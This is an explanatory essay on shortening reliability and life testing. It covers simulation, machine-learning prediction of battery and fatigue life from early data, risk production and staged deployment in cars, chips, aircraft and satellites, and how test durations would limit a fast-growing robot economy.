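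At 1,000 kilometres a day, a car finishes the road test in a month. Testing through a year of weather sets the minimum time, and it cannot fit into a 12-month programme because engineers need a car to test before the year begins. An 18-month programme would leave six months for everything else. The draft allows testing out of season and in climate chambers if the results are as good as those from the road, so the minimum may turn out to be shorter. Both are still physical tests, and makers would have to test real cars for conditions that a chamber cannot reproduce.

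Zhu says that even a small change to a car needs a winter, a summer and 30,000 kilometres of road testing. Lu Fang, who chairs Dongfeng's Voyah brand, argues that a car developed quickly is no worse if it has passed every required test. That is reasonable, but it means development can't take less time than the required tests.

### Would better physics remove the need for most tests?

Simulation could achieve more than the record of carmakers in a hurry suggests. There are far fewer materials in use than designs, and a maker that has measured an alloy's damage law once can apply it to every later bracket made of that alloy. Simulation can try thousands of combinations of load, temperature and flaw, while a laboratory can test only a handful. It can also treat each failure mechanism separately, so that a fast one does not mask a slow one. Physical tests can mislead too, as the short-circuit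 test on the 787's battery did. If scientists could calculate a damage law from a metal's atoms and crystal grains, makers would also need to test fewer coupons.

Sceptics reply that nobody should trust such a model until its predictions have matched how real parts aged, and that collecting this evidence takes as long as the tests the model would replace.

The reply is mostly wrong for small changes, because the ageing data already exist. Suppose the bracket's maker thickens it by 10%, which lowers the stress at the hole by about 9%. Life grows by a factor of 1.1^m, which is 1.46 if m is 4 and 1.77 if m is 6. If the old bracket has lasted ten years in service, the new one should last between 14.6 and 17.7 years. The same uncertainty about m gave the original prediction a range of 4.9 to 15.5 years. Comparing a new part with a proven one cancels most of the error, because both have the same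 material, loads and unknowns.

Simulation can replace a physical test only if the redesign doesn't change how the equipment fails. The extra bearing in the DESI motors looked like a small improvement, but a model that assumed a perfectly aligned shaft would have missed the wear the bearing caused. Makers can run a life test on a few units whenever a change affects how parts touch, seal or heat one another, and rely on calculation for other changes.

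Sceptics of simulation are mostly right about slow mechanisms in new materials. If a better model justified extrapolating creep results to ten times the test duration, instead of the usual three, a part that must last 100,000 hours would still need a test of about 14 months, down from almost four years. For a jet-engine part that must last 20,000 hours, the test would shorten from nine months to twelve weeks.

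To justify a tenfold extrapolation, engineers would have to show that it works, but they don't need a new ten-year test because laboratories have already kept some steels under load for decades. Engineers can build a model from the early results alone, predict the rest, and compare the predictions with what happened. This check is good evidence for another alloy that ages the same way, but weak evidence for one with a different chemistry, which may change in ways the old steels never did. Calculating which compounds are stable at the working temperature could have warned of the particles that weakened the high-chromium steels in power stations, but could not have reliably predicted how soon they would appear.

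Even so, a maker can begin ageing coupons of a promising alloy or adhesive years before it designs a part to make from it, and may then be able to launch the part almost as soon as the design is finished. But the maker has to guess which materials it will want, and age many that it never uses.

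## Can machine learning predict lifetime from early data?

Machine learning can predict lifetime from early data for some products. A program trained on batteries run to failure can use data from a similar new battery's first 50 to 100 charges to predict how many charges it will last, with an average error of about 7% to 15%. In an ordinary degradation test, engineers choose a curve and extend it, whereas a learning program uses earlier units to find which early readings go with a long life. The program therefore needs data from units already run to failure, and it predicts poorly for materials those units did not contain.

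### A hundred cycles instead of a thousand

Batteries are the best-studied case because they wear out within months, testing machines record their voltage and current throughout, and many laboratories publish the results. A battery's cycle life is the number of charge-discharge cycles it completes before its capacity falls to a set share of its rated value, usually 80%. If each charge and each discharge takes an hour, 1,000 cycles take 83 days.

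In *Data-driven prediction of battery cycle life before capacity degradation* (2019), Severson and colleagues tested 124 commercial lithium iron phosphate cells under various fast-charging conditions. The cells lasted between 150 and 2,300 cycles. Using data from the first 100 cycles, the best model predicted the lifetimes of cells it had not been trained on with an average error of 9.1%. Another model used the first five cycles to sort cells into long-lived and short-lived groups, and misclassified 4.9% of them.

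In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia and colleagues (2020) used this kind of prediction to search 224 ten-minute charging recipes for those that made the same type of cell last longest. Their program predicted each cell's life from its early cycles and used the predictions to choose which recipes to try next. It found long-lasting recipes in 16 days, whereas running every recipe to the end would have taken more than 500. Part of that saving came from stopping tests early and part from skipping poor recipes. The 500-day figure is also partly due to a shortage of testing machines, since a laboratory that could run every recipe at once would wait only as long as its longest-lived cells lasted.

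Both experiments are good evidence that a program can rank charging recipes for a familiar battery, but they are weak evidence about unfamiliar batteries because they used only one model of cell from one maker.

### Which early signals carry information?

Capacity is a poor early signal of a battery's lifetime because a battery can be damaged without losing capacity. In the 2019 experiment, the median cell held 0.2% more charge after 100 cycles than when it was new.

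Severson and colleagues suggested an explanation. Makers usually give a battery's negative electrode more room for lithium than it needs, so the battery can still deliver its full charge after some of the electrode's material stops working. But the remaining material then has to hold more lithium, which slightly changes the voltage at which the battery delivers each part of that charge. When the spare room runs out, lithium begins to deposit as metal during charging, and capacity falls quickly. Engineers call this bend in the capacity curve a knee.

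The most useful signal in that experiment compares two discharges:

ΔQ(V) = Q₁₀₀(V) − Q₁₀(V)

Here Q₁₀₀(V) is the charge the cell has delivered in its hundredth discharge by the time its voltage has dropped to V, and Q₁₀(V) is the same for the tenth. If nothing inside the cell has changed, ΔQ is zero at every voltage. The more ΔQ varies with voltage, the more the cell has aged. On logarithmic scales, the variance of ΔQ had a correlation of −0.93 with cycle life.

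*Early Cycle Charge Trajectory Generative Prediction and Full Life Cycle Health Management* (2026) finds that the shape of the curve also carries the signal in iron-chromium flow batteries, which store energy in tanks of liquid. Its model predicts later charging curves from nine early cycles with an error below 1%. Predicting these curves is much easier than predicting a lifetime, because a battery's voltage stays within a narrow range all its life.

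*Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts the readings into physical quantities before making a prediction. It fits an electrochemical model to each cell's early charging and discharging curves to estimate 14 quantities, such as how easily lithium moves through each electrode and the resistance of the film that grows on the negative one. It also records how much each quantity has changed by the fiftieth cycle. A linear formula then gives the cycle life, with weights that depend on temperature and charging speed. The film's resistance matters more in cells that run at 45 °C, which makes sense because heat speeds up the reaction that grows the film and uses up lithium. Small and large cells share these quantities, so a program can apply what it learns from one size to the other.

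Observing for longer improves the prediction. In *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries* (2026), the error fell as the model received data from the first 5, 10 and then 20 cycles. In the same study, cells from some batches had very different lives under nominally identical conditions. A prediction from the design alone cannot account for such differences, but readings from each cell may reveal them.

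A learned model also misses damage that its training tests left out. A car that travels 400 km on a charge and 15,000 km a year would take 27 years to use 1,000 full cycles. It would be parked for most of that time, with its battery still aging. A model trained on 83-day tests predicts the result of an 83-day test, which includes very little of the damage from standing idle.

### Batteries unlike those in the training data

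*Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* (2025), published in *Energy & Environmental Science* in September 2026, describes a model trained on 13 public collections of lithium-ion test data. Its inputs are a cell's voltage and current curves and a written description of the cell's materials, format, temperature and charging protocol. Parts of the network specialise in particular electrode materials, formats and temperatures, and the description determines which parts process the cell's data.

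Its average error was 15.1% on cells held back from those collections, 22.7% lower than the next-best model's. Of the 115 ageing conditions tested, 55 were absent from the training data, and the model's lead was about the same on those. But a condition counts as new if any one of ten factors differs, so some of the 55 may differ from a familiar condition only in how fast the cell charges. Training the model further on some cells from each collection lowered the average error across 12 of the collections to 13.7%.

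The model did much worse on types of battery it had not been trained on, with "high prediction errors" for sodium-ion cells, zinc-ion cells and large industrial lithium-ion cells. After its developers retrained it on a few cells of each kind with known lifetimes, its errors were lower than those of the best competing method by 19% for sodium-ion, 31% for zinc-ion and 42% for the industrial cells. These reductions are relative, so a 31% reduction could mean an error of 14% instead of 20%, or 34% instead of 50%.

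Zhang and colleagues obtained better results on a narrower problem. They trained their model on public data from small cylindrical cells of 1.1 to 3.5 ampere-hours and tested it on 123 flat pouch cells of 73 to 84 ampere-hours. The pouch cells were of eight types, some with silicon in the negative electrode. They came from the battery maker Farasis, which supported the work and whose engineers were among the authors. Most of the small cells lost capacity at a steady or slowing rate, while most of the large ones eventually lost it at an increasing rate.

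| Test batteries | Cycles observed | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Same cell model as in training, fast-charging recipes (2019) | 100 | 9.1% |
| Cells held back from 13 lithium-ion collections | Up to 100 | 15.1% |
| Large pouch cells, after training on small cylindrical ones | 50 | 9.1% for single cells, 6.4% for group averages |
| Sodium-ion, zinc-ion and large industrial cells, without retraining | Up to 100 | High |

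The rows are not strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues counted a cell as worn out at 90% of its initial capacity instead of 80%. Lives in the 13 collections ranged from 102 to 4,999 cycles, so 100 cycles covered almost the whole life of some cells and 2% of the life of others. The physical model also requires knowing the thickness, porosity and particle size of the electrodes, which a maker knows for its own cells but an outsider usually does not.

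The evidence supports predicting the life of a lithium-ion cell of a new size or shape without running any to failure, but it doesn't support doing so for a battery with a different chemistry. A maker would first have to run some cells of the new chemistry to failure, which takes 83 days if they last 1,000 cycles at two hours each. Testing later versions of the same battery could then take about four days, the time for 50 cycles.

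### Predicting fatigue from microscope images

Metal can also show signs of weakness long before it breaks. It deforms when planes of atoms slide past one another, and fatigue cracks tend to start where this sliding is concentrated in a few bands. An electron microscope can show these bands after the metal has been stretched once, so their pattern in one short test might indicate how well the metal will withstand half a million loads.

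Calvat, Sparks and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Material Spatial Intelligence for Discovery of Governing Microstructural Features*, tried this on ten alloys, including steels, nickel alloys and four printed metals. They stretched each one by up to about 2.5% and mapped its grains and sliding bands over an area less than a millimetre wide. They trained neural networks to predict six properties, including fatigue strength, from small tiles of these maps. To measure fatigue strength directly, they loaded specimens twice a second for 500,000 cycles, which takes almost three days. If a specimen survived, they raised the load and repeated the test until it broke.

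The networks trained on three-quarters of each map and made predictions for the remaining quarter. This shows that they can recognise a known alloy from a part of it they have not seen, but not that they can predict the strength of a new alloy. The smallest tiles gave 10,752 training images but only ten fatigue strengths, so a network could do well by identifying the alloy and recalling its strength. Training on nine alloys and predicting the strength of the tenth would be a better check. Calvat and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and say that new materials or loading conditions may require substantial additional data.

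They estimate that the method determines fatigue properties 30 to 100 times faster than conventional tests. The time saved depends on how long the conventional test takes. At 50 cycles a second, a specimen reaches 500,000 cycles in less than three hours.

Predicting creep early would save more time, because creep tests can take months or years, but Calvat and colleagues did not measure creep. In a supplement, they propose that models like theirs could link microscope images to creep over thousands of hours and to fatigue over as many as billions of cycles. They expect this to reduce the number of rounds of testing before formal qualification. They also warn that a change in temperature can cause different kinds of deformation, such as grains sliding along their boundaries. Briefly stretching a specimen may not reveal these. A model would also first need specimens that had crept for a long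 time to learn what early creep looks like.

### Choosing the next stress while the test runs

A chip maker normally sets the temperature, voltage and length of a test before it starts. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (Elhagrasy, Hill and Ivanov, 2026) instead describes a program that chooses each stress based on the measurements so far. The program is designed to estimate how quickly a transistor's switching voltage drifts with age. To do this, it has to push the drift to 0.09 volts before electromigration or breakdown of the insulating oxide destroys the device.

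At each step the program picks one of 288 combinations of voltage, current, temperature and duration, and it updates its estimate of the drift after every reading. It also rehearses thousands of possible sequences, favoring the promising ones, as some game-playing programs do. It succeeded in 20% of the first 500 of 5,000 rehearsals. In the last 500, it succeeded in 54% and destroyed the device in 46%. By comparison, a fixed stress succeeded in 22% of attempts and random choices in 16%.

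These results come from a simulation of a single device, which the program could age 5,000 times. A real chip ages only once, so engineers would have to rehearse on a simulated copy and hope that it resembled the chip. The outcome also depends heavily on the device. In shorter runs of 500 rehearsals, the program succeeded 15% of the time on the standard device, 83% on one whose parameters were 10% more favourable, and never on one whose parameters were 10% less favourable. Four times as many rehearsals did not help there.

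The simulation also gave the exact amount of damage from electromigration and oxide breakdown. In a real chip, engineers would have to infer this from changes in wire resistance and leakage current. Elhagrasy and colleagues therefore regard their result as an upper limit on how well more realistic versions could do.

The result also doesn't show that a test would be shorter. The best sequence had 119 steps, and the shortest step the program could choose was 50 hours, so the sequence would take at least 5,950 hours, or about eight months. The standard operating-life test takes 1,000 hours. The step lengths come from the simulation's settings, and a real test might be much faster, but the experiment measured how often the program succeeded, not how much time it saved.

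Computer simulation can also improve a test plan before the test starts. *A General Simulation-Based Optimisation Framework for Multipoint Constant-Stress Accelerated Life Tests* (McGrath and Burke, 2025) simulates thousands of tests to find the plan that best predicts life in normal use. In one example with 100 parts and a fixed test length, the best plan puts 82 parts at a low stress and 18 at the highest. The typical error in the predicted median life is about 8%, and using three or four stress levels does not reduce it. But two levels are enough only if the engineers have chosen the right formula relating stress to life, because checking whether the line between the two levels bends requires a third.

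Every such plan needs a rough estimate of the answer before it begins. McGrath and Burke get their estimate from a preliminary test, and note that engineers can also use data from similar parts or a statistical guess. In their example, the preliminary test uses 180 parts, which is more than the plan itself uses.

### Four kinds of saving

A manufacturer could use machine learning predictions of lifetime to send fewer bad designs to testing, plan tests better, stop them earlier, or skip them. The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

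| Saving | Best evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer failed designs sent to test | A search of 224 charging recipes that took 16 days | Good for lithium-ion batteries, only a proposal for new alloys |
| Better test plans | Simulated chips and simulated life tests | Promising, but with no measured saving of time |
| Earlier stopping | Errors of 7% to 15% after 50 to 100 battery cycles | Good for familiar kinds of battery, poor for new chemistries |
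| No test at all | Predictions for 11 groups of untested pouch cells | Weak, and limited to designs that had relatives on test |

Screening out bad designs saves time even if the final test stays the same. Suppose half of a battery maker's designs fall short and a full life test takes 83 days. The maker tests an average of one bad design before a good one, so finding a good design takes an average of 167 days. Suppose also that a prediction after four days catches 90% of the bad designs and never rejects a good one. If the maker fully tests only the designs that pass this screen, the average falls to about 95 days. If the maker relies on the prediction alone, the average is about eight days, but one in eleven of the designs it accepts will be bad.

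Makers that stop a test early can allow for the uncertainty by designing the battery to last longer than required. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution and average 15%, a design needs a predicted life of about 1,320 cycles for 90% confidence that it will reach 1,000. With an average error of 7%, it needs about 1,130. These margins are for the typical cell, not the weakest 1%, and they would need to be wider if large errors are more common than a normal distribution implies.

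Zhang and colleagues' program chose 26 of 37 groups of cells to observe for 50 cycles. It predicted the lifetimes of the 11 untested groups with an average error of 7.4%, using only their temperature and charging and discharging speeds. The program generally observed some groups of each cell type, so the untested groups were mostly familiar designs under different conditions. Predicting the lifetime of a new material from its recipe would be much harder.

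Zhang and colleagues report that their method cut evaluation time by 98%, from 1,333 days to 33. Both figures assume a testing machine that holds eight cells at a time, so for most of the 1,333 days cells are waiting for a place. If every cell could be tested at once, a full test would take 83 days and 50 cycles would take four, a saving of 95%. The maker would then do better to observe all 123 cells than only 63, because the answer is slightly more accurate and takes no longer to get. Leaving cells out saves machines, electricity and prototypes, but it saves time only when there are too few places to test every cell at once.

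The developers of the pretrained battery model suggest using its early predictions to choose which designs to drop and which cells in a factory need a closer look, then correcting the model with results from full life tests on the selected designs.

### Could a much more capable AI do without new ageing data?

The best argument that machine learning could predict lifetime from early data is that existing data contain more information than people have extracted. When *Pretrained battery transformer (PBT)* compared models trained on the same batteries, its own model made better predictions from one cycle than the next-best model did from 100. The model also improved steadily as its developers trained it on more of their data, and much more data could be added. Its training collection, which its developers call the largest to date, holds only 977 batteries, and 418 of its 532 ageing conditions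 have just one battery each. Companies also have their own records, such as those for the Farasis cells, which came from five years of development.

A more capable system could combine such records with physics and with reports of old failures from other industries. It might find that an additive in a new adhesive had made a different product brittle 20 years earlier. It could also choose designs whose ageing is already understood and avoid materials that would need a long test.

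The best argument against using machine learning to predict lifetime from early data is that no amount of reasoning can recover information the data do not contain. Suppose a new adhesive either lasts 20 years or reacts slowly with a trace impurity and fails after five, and every existing record fits both possibilities. A more sophisticated program could not tell from those records which is true any better than a simple one could.

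A model could calculate the speed of the reaction from the laws of physics, but the calculation would have to be extremely accurate. Chemists commonly consider a calculated energy accurate if it is within about 0.043 eV of the true value. At 25 °C, an error of that size in the activation energy changes the reaction's speed by a factor of 5.4, so a predicted life of ten years could mean anything from less than two years to 54.

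Measuring the reaction is often easier than calculating it, and a more capable system could save a lot of time by measuring it early. If damage builds up steadily over ten years, about 0.1% of it occurs in the first four days. If the system could identify which change to look for and had an instrument sensitive enough to detect it, four days of new ageing data might be enough.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a late failure has already begun when the measurement is made. Wear, the growth of films inside a battery and the sliding that leads to fatigue usually start early. The particles that weakened high-chromium steels formed late, so a short measurement might have found nothing to extrapolate. For redesigns in familiar materials, a far more capable AI could plausibly predict lifetime without new ageing data in most cases. For a new material, it would more likely replace a long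 test with a short, well-chosen one, and some risk of an unexpected late failure would remain.

A model would be much more useful if it could identify its unreliable predictions, because the maker could then test only those. The pretrained battery model generally gave higher uncertainty to its less accurate predictions, but its developers call this evidence preliminary. Models also learn to estimate uncertainty from past cases, so their uncertainty estimates are least reliable for failure mechanisms absent from those cases.

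## Can equipment be deployed while it is still being tested?

Some makers deploy equipment before its tests end, but limit how many units are at risk, how hard those units work, or how much damage a failure can do. The tests take just as long but no longer delay first use. This approach suits cheap machines that work away from people. It works less well for a fleet that grows quickly, because the fleet may multiply many times before its oldest machines show a fault.

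### Building before the tests end

A maker can start production before a customer's tests end and ship nothing until they do, so it risks only money. The industry calls this risk production. Samsung and SK Hynix did it with HBM4, the generation of high-bandwidth memory after the one that took Samsung 19 months to get through Nvidia's tests. According to ZDNet Korea's *HBM 공급 프로세스 달라졌다…삼성·SK 모두 리스크 양산* (2026), HBM takes about four months to make, and Nvidia planned to finish its tests at the end of March 2026. A company that waited for a pass would have had nothing to ship until late July. Both companies appear to have started in the second half of 2025, knowing that a serious fault or a drop in demand would leave them with unsold stock. If the chip passes, a 50-day round of testing adds no delay, because it fits within the four months of manufacturing.

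Industry sources said SK Hynix began mass-production shipments of HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*). Samsung was still waiting for a volume order in mid-July and had sold Nvidia only evaluation samples (Wang, 2026, *Samsung has yet to receive HBM4 volume-production order from Nvidia, Dealsite reports*).

The maker and the customer can also share the risk of starting production before testing is finished. Law Insider's *Risk Start Wafers Sample Clauses* reproduces a clause from a contract between the Chinese chip manufacturer SMIC and the memory company Spansion. SMIC may start making wafers early, but it may not ship them until all the qualification tests are complete. Spansion pays the full price if the wafers meet the standard. If they fail, and both companies had agreed to start them, each pays half.

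The US military went further with the F-35 fighter and accepted aircraft while testing continued. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected in 2006. Its director of acquisition, Michael Sullivan, told a House subcommittee that similar plans had led to delays and cost overruns, and that the services "should fly before they buy", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By 2022 development was years behind schedule, but the programme was buying up to 152 aircraft a year, Defense One (2022) reported. GAO warned that every aircraft built before operational testing ended could add to the cost of later repairs. Defense News, reporting on the same GAO review, said one-third of F-35s could be delivered before that testing was complete. The F-35 did not reach full-rate production, the point at which a programme has shown acceptable performance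 and reliability, until March 2024, according to GAO (2024).

Some of the expected retrofit cost was for upgrades that were planned regardless of any faults in the aircraft. Building aircraft early also did not always get them into use early. In 2024, Lockheed Martin was running out of space for finished jets that it could not deliver because an upgrade was late, according to Navy Times' *Lockheed running out of parking space amid F-35 delays, says watchdog*.

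### Starting with a few

A limited release puts a few units into real service and holds back the rest. Planet, an American company that photographs the Earth from small satellites, bases its engineering on this approach. It launched four prototypes of its Dove satellite, each about 30 cm long, in 2013 and a fleet of 28 in 2014, according to eoPortal, a directory of Earth observation missions. Planet says it makes small improvements to every design, tests them in space and uses the results to change the next design, instead of trying to perfect each satellite before launch. Planet (2021) counts 14 versions in seven years, with a design cycle of three to six months. Soulage, Gilmore and colleagues describe how its engineers adapted the assembly line and the development process so that work on several versions could overlap.

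A fault that takes 12 months to appear in orbit would therefore be discovered two to four design cycles later. A larger release is also more likely to include a unit with a fault that affects only some units. Four prototypes are enough if the fault affects every unit, but if it affects 5% of units, there is an 81% chance that none of four prototypes has it and a 24% chance that none of 28 satellites does.

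In aviation, FAA rules allow a narrower kind of limited release through a provisional certificate. A maker can apply for one after flying a prototype for at least 50 hours and setting up an inspection and maintenance programme. The certificate covers uses such as crew training and demonstration flights, but not ordinary passenger service.

### Lighter work and spare units

Derating means running equipment below the load it could carry. When damage rises steeply with load, a small reduction can greatly extend life. For the steel bracket, whose life falls with the fifth power of stress, a 20% cut in stress triples the life. For the generator insulation, with an exponent of 9, a 10% cut in voltage multiplies the life by 2.6. A maker that has shown three years of life at full load could offer the bracket for nine years at 80% load, if the exponent is right. Derating does little against rust,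 which continues even under light load.

NASA normally ran the space shuttle's main engines below full power, which it saved for emergencies. *Space Shuttle Main Engine (SSME)* (Van Hooser, 2011) gives the nominal level as 104.5% of the engine's original rating and full power as 109%.

Buyers can make a similar trade-off by accepting lower speeds. TrendForce's *NVIDIA May Relax HBM4 Specs* (2026) reported that SK Hynix's HBM4 had struggled in early reliability tests at around 11 gigabits per second on each connection. Industry sources expected Nvidia to buy some memory rated at 10.6 gigabits alongside the 11.7-gigabit memory it preferred. The 10.6-gigabit memory would be about 9% slower, but accepting it would make it easier for all three memory companies to supply enough. Nvidia had not confirmed the plan.

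A maker can also send spare units instead of proving each one will last. Planet needed about 120 Doves in orbit to photograph the whole Earth every day, and it chose a simple design with little backup inside each satellite, according to the space magazine ROOM (2016). Losing one or two hardly affects the service. If each satellite has a 5% chance of failing early and Planet launches 132, the chance that fewer than 120 survive is under 2%. Proving by test that 99% of satellites will survive would take 230 of them, more than the whole fleet.

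Long tests would also have prevented only some of Planet's losses. Its 2021 presentation lists 32 launches and three launch failures, so about one rocket in eleven failed, regardless of how well the satellites were made.

Spares do not help against a shared fault. If all 132 satellites contain the same battery and it fails after eight months, the 12 spares fail too.

### Replacing, inspecting and testing ahead of the fleet

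Inspection lets a machine stay in service if damage becomes visible well before it becomes dangerous. The FAA tells aircraft makers to base inspections on the time a crack takes to grow from the smallest size an inspector can detect to the largest the structure can tolerate. If this takes 12,000 flights, inspecting every 4,000 gives at least two chances to find the crack. If each inspection finds 90% of such cracks, two will miss 1%. The FAA does not accept inspection alone against widespread fatigue damage, because inspectors cannot reliably find its many small cracks.

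Some parts, such as landing gear, are hard to protect by inspection, so the maker sets a replacement age for them, as it does for engine disks. The FAA's starting point is to divide the tested life by three and adjust the result for the number of parts tested, the variation in the material and the severity of the test loads. In principle, a maker could put a part into service with a short limit and raise it as the test continues. After 6,000 simulated landings, a limit of 2,000 would last more than three years on an aircraft that makes 600 landings a year.

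Deploying equipment while it is still being tested depends on keeping the test units older than anything in service, as the FAA does when it limits airliners to half the flights simulated on the fatigue rig. NASA did the same for the shuttle's manoeuvring thrusters. Its *Space Shuttle Fleet Leader Program at WSTF* describes how engineers at the White Sands Test Facility in New Mexico ran complete propulsion systems on the ground, starting in 1989, to find age-related faults before they appeared in the shuttles. The engineers simulated both the flights and the maintenance periods between them, so the hardware had time to corrode as well as wear. They measured how fast chips grew in the thrusters' protective coatings, which helped NASA decide whether a chipped thruster could fly again. They also fired a leaking thruster to learn whether a crew could safely do so in orbit.

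The main engines also built up most of their running time on the ground. According to Van Hooser, the engines, which each had a service life of 55 flights, had fired for a total of 1,091,096 seconds, or about 303 hours, by January 2011. Flights made up less than a fifth of that total, with three engines running for roughly eight minutes each on 132 missions.

### Changing one part at a time

If each new module in a machine has a 5% chance of a serious hidden fault, replacing ten modules at once gives a 40% chance of at least one fault. Replacing only one carries less risk, and engineers know where to look first if the machine starts failing in a new way. But ten changes made one after another take far longer to reach customers, and a new module can damage an old one, as the extra bearing did in the DESI motors.

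SK Hynix followed this approach with HBM4. It kept its established packaging process and the fifth generation of its most advanced memory process, which it had already used in HBM3E, according to TrendForce (2025). Samsung moved to the sixth generation and to a more advanced controlling chip at the base of the stack. In early 2026, ZDNet Korea reported, many in the industry rated Samsung's version higher, and SK Hynix was struggling at top speed. SK Hynix was still first to ship to Nvidia in volume. A comparison of two companies can't show that the smaller change was the reason, especially since SK Hynix was already Nvidia's main supplier.

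### When is early use worth the risk?

A maker can compare what it gains by starting early with what it expects to lose. For each machine, early use pays if:

v × D > p × L

Here v is the monthly gain over whatever equipment would otherwise do the job, and D is the number of months saved. p is the chance that the design has a serious fault that the remaining tests would have caught, and L is the average loss per machine if there is such a fault. The highest chance of a fault that the maker should accept is vD/L. The number of machines cancels out, as long as a fleet-wide failure costs no more per machine than the failure of a single machine.

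The figures in the table are invented for illustration, with six months saved in each case.

| Machine | Gain from early use | Average loss if the design is faulty | Highest acceptable chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse robot | $6,000 | $11,000, to replace it and cover its work for a month | 55% |
| Bearing deep inside a paper mill | $30,000 | $3.5 million, for a week's shutdown | 0.9% |
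| Airliner | $6 million | $170 million, if one aircraft in 20 crashes | 3.5% |

The robot is worth deploying even if the chance that its design is faulty is just under 50%. If it fails, somebody swaps it for another and sends it back to the factory, where engineers can see what broke. A satellite costs more to replace, but nobody is aboard. If a robot's battery could start a fire among workers, L would be far larger and the answer might change.

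The bearing may cost only a few thousand dollars, but the mill has to stop while workers remove it. The new bearing also brings little gain, because the old type works almost as well. If the mill can isolate the machine or route work around it, L falls sharply and the mill may be able to try the new bearing at once.

The loss for the airliner is based on an assumed 250 people aboard, $150 million for the aircraft, and about $13 million for each life, close to the figure US transport officials use to judge safety rules. When the 787 entered service before its fatigue test ended, Boeing had finished the other tests the FAA required, and the test rig continued to simulate more flights than any 787 in service had flown, which lowered both p and L.

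In all three cases the maker should keep the test running after deployment. If the test finds a fault in time, the maker can replace parts on a schedule, which usually costs much less than waiting for them to break.

### When the fleet grows quickly

Field experience is a slower warning than it appears when a fleet is growing. The arithmetic here is a simple illustration and comes from no published study. Suppose that a fleet doubles every T months and that a fault appears when a machine reaches age a. By the time the oldest machines show the fault, the fleet has grown by a factor of:

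2^(a/T)

If the fault takes 12 months to appear, a fleet that doubles every three months will have doubled four times by then, compared with once for a fleet that doubles every year. An owner who began with 1,000 machines and doubled every three months would have 16,000 with the same fault, 8,000 of them less than three months old. If the factory keeps building the old design for another three months while engineers find a fix, the total reaches 32,000. With yearly doubling, the fleet would have about 2,400 machines at that point.

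Owners can detect a fault sooner by using a test rig that ages machines faster than normal use, or by putting a pilot batch to work before the rest. The table shows how much the fleet has grown by the time a 12-month fault appears.

| Fleet doubles every | Field experience alone | Rig that ages machines four times as fast | Pilot batch with a six-month head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
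| 6 months | 4 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 16 times | 2 times | 4 times |

The pilot batch delays the fleet's growth by six months, in which the fastest-growing fleet would have doubled twice. To hold that fleet to a single doubling before the fault appears, the pilot would need a nine-month head start, and the owner might as well wait the full 12 months. The rig causes no such delay, but accelerating the test by a factor of four is harder, and less certain, for machines that already run day and night.

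Early failures can reveal a fault before most machines fail. If the typical machine fails at 12 months and lifetimes follow the Weibull formula with a β of 3, about 1% of the first machines fail within three months. An owner who notices ten failures among 1,000 machines, and recognises a common cause, learns of the fault when the fast-growing fleet has only doubled. With a β of 5, the same ten failures take about five months to appear, and by then the fleet has grown 3.3 times. A fault with an incubation period causes no such early failures.

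Fast growth also makes replacement faster. A factory that doubles the fleet every three months builds about 23% of the fleet's size each month, so at that rate it could replace every machine in a little over four months. Half of the faulty machines would still have at least nine months to run when the first ones failed. A factory that doubles the fleet every year would need about 17 months to replace every machine. If the machines are cheap and fail harmlessly, the owner may lose only a few months of output. The loss is much worse if the faulty machines also run the factory, because its output then falls as they break.

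### Mixing designs

An owner who cannot wait for testing to finish can build two different designs, so that one fault does not stop the whole fleet. If each design has an independent 20% chance of a serious fault, the chance that both have one is 4%.

| Fleet | Chance of losing nothing | Chance of losing half | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 80% | None | 20% |
| Two designs, half each | 64% | 32% | 4% |

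Splitting the fleet between two designs leaves the expected loss at 20% of the fleet, but cuts the chance of losing everything from one in five to one in 25. That is worth paying for when half a fleet can keep essential work going. The owner needs two sets of tools, spare parts and tests, and will probably have to accept that one design is less productive than the other.

Nvidia gets some of this protection by buying memory from more than one company. SK Hynix had reportedly secured about 60% of Nvidia's HBM4 orders, so a fault in SK Hynix's memory would affect only that share of the supply. The protection disappears if the designs share a vulnerable part. Two robots from different makers may use the same bearing or battery cell, and the owner may not know.

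Keeping an older, proven design in the fleet is a safer hedge than adding another new one, because its faults have had time to appear. But its share shrinks as the fleet grows if the factory stops making it. If the factory switches entirely to a new design and the first new machines begin to fail after 12 months, the old design will still make up half of a fleet that doubles every year, but only 6% of one that doubles every three months. To keep the old design at a third of the fleet, the owner has to keep giving it a third of the factory's output.

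## How much would testing time slow an economy of machines that build machines?

Making more of an approved machine takes no new life tests, so testing would hardly slow an economy that grew by copying its machines. It would slow an economy more if growth came from improving them. If makers design the next machine while they test the last one, testing mostly delays them by some months. The delay becomes severe only when designs improve much faster than the tests can finish.

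### How fast could machines multiply?

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate how quickly robots could multiply once AI can direct all the work of making them. They tentatively put the first doubling at about a year and call the paper a rough research note.

Estimates that such an economy could double in about a year rest partly on comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022 US manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of buildings and machines they used, so replacing that capital out of their own output would take about two years. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. Another method compares a robot's earnings with its price. A robot that works day and night, at twice the pace of an average labourer on $40,000 a year, does $240,000 of work a year and earns back a price of $100,000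 in five months. Building factories quickly is expensive, so this estimate also comes to about a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) contains a similar payback calculation and concludes that doubling times measured in months "could well be on the table".

The number of robots grows at a constant rate if the technology stays the same, but that rate doubles if robots become twice as easy to make. Judging from how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate doubles. It uses biology to estimate the eventual limit on how fast robots can multiply. Fruit flies can double in number in days and rats in about six weeks, so robots might one day double in days or weeks.

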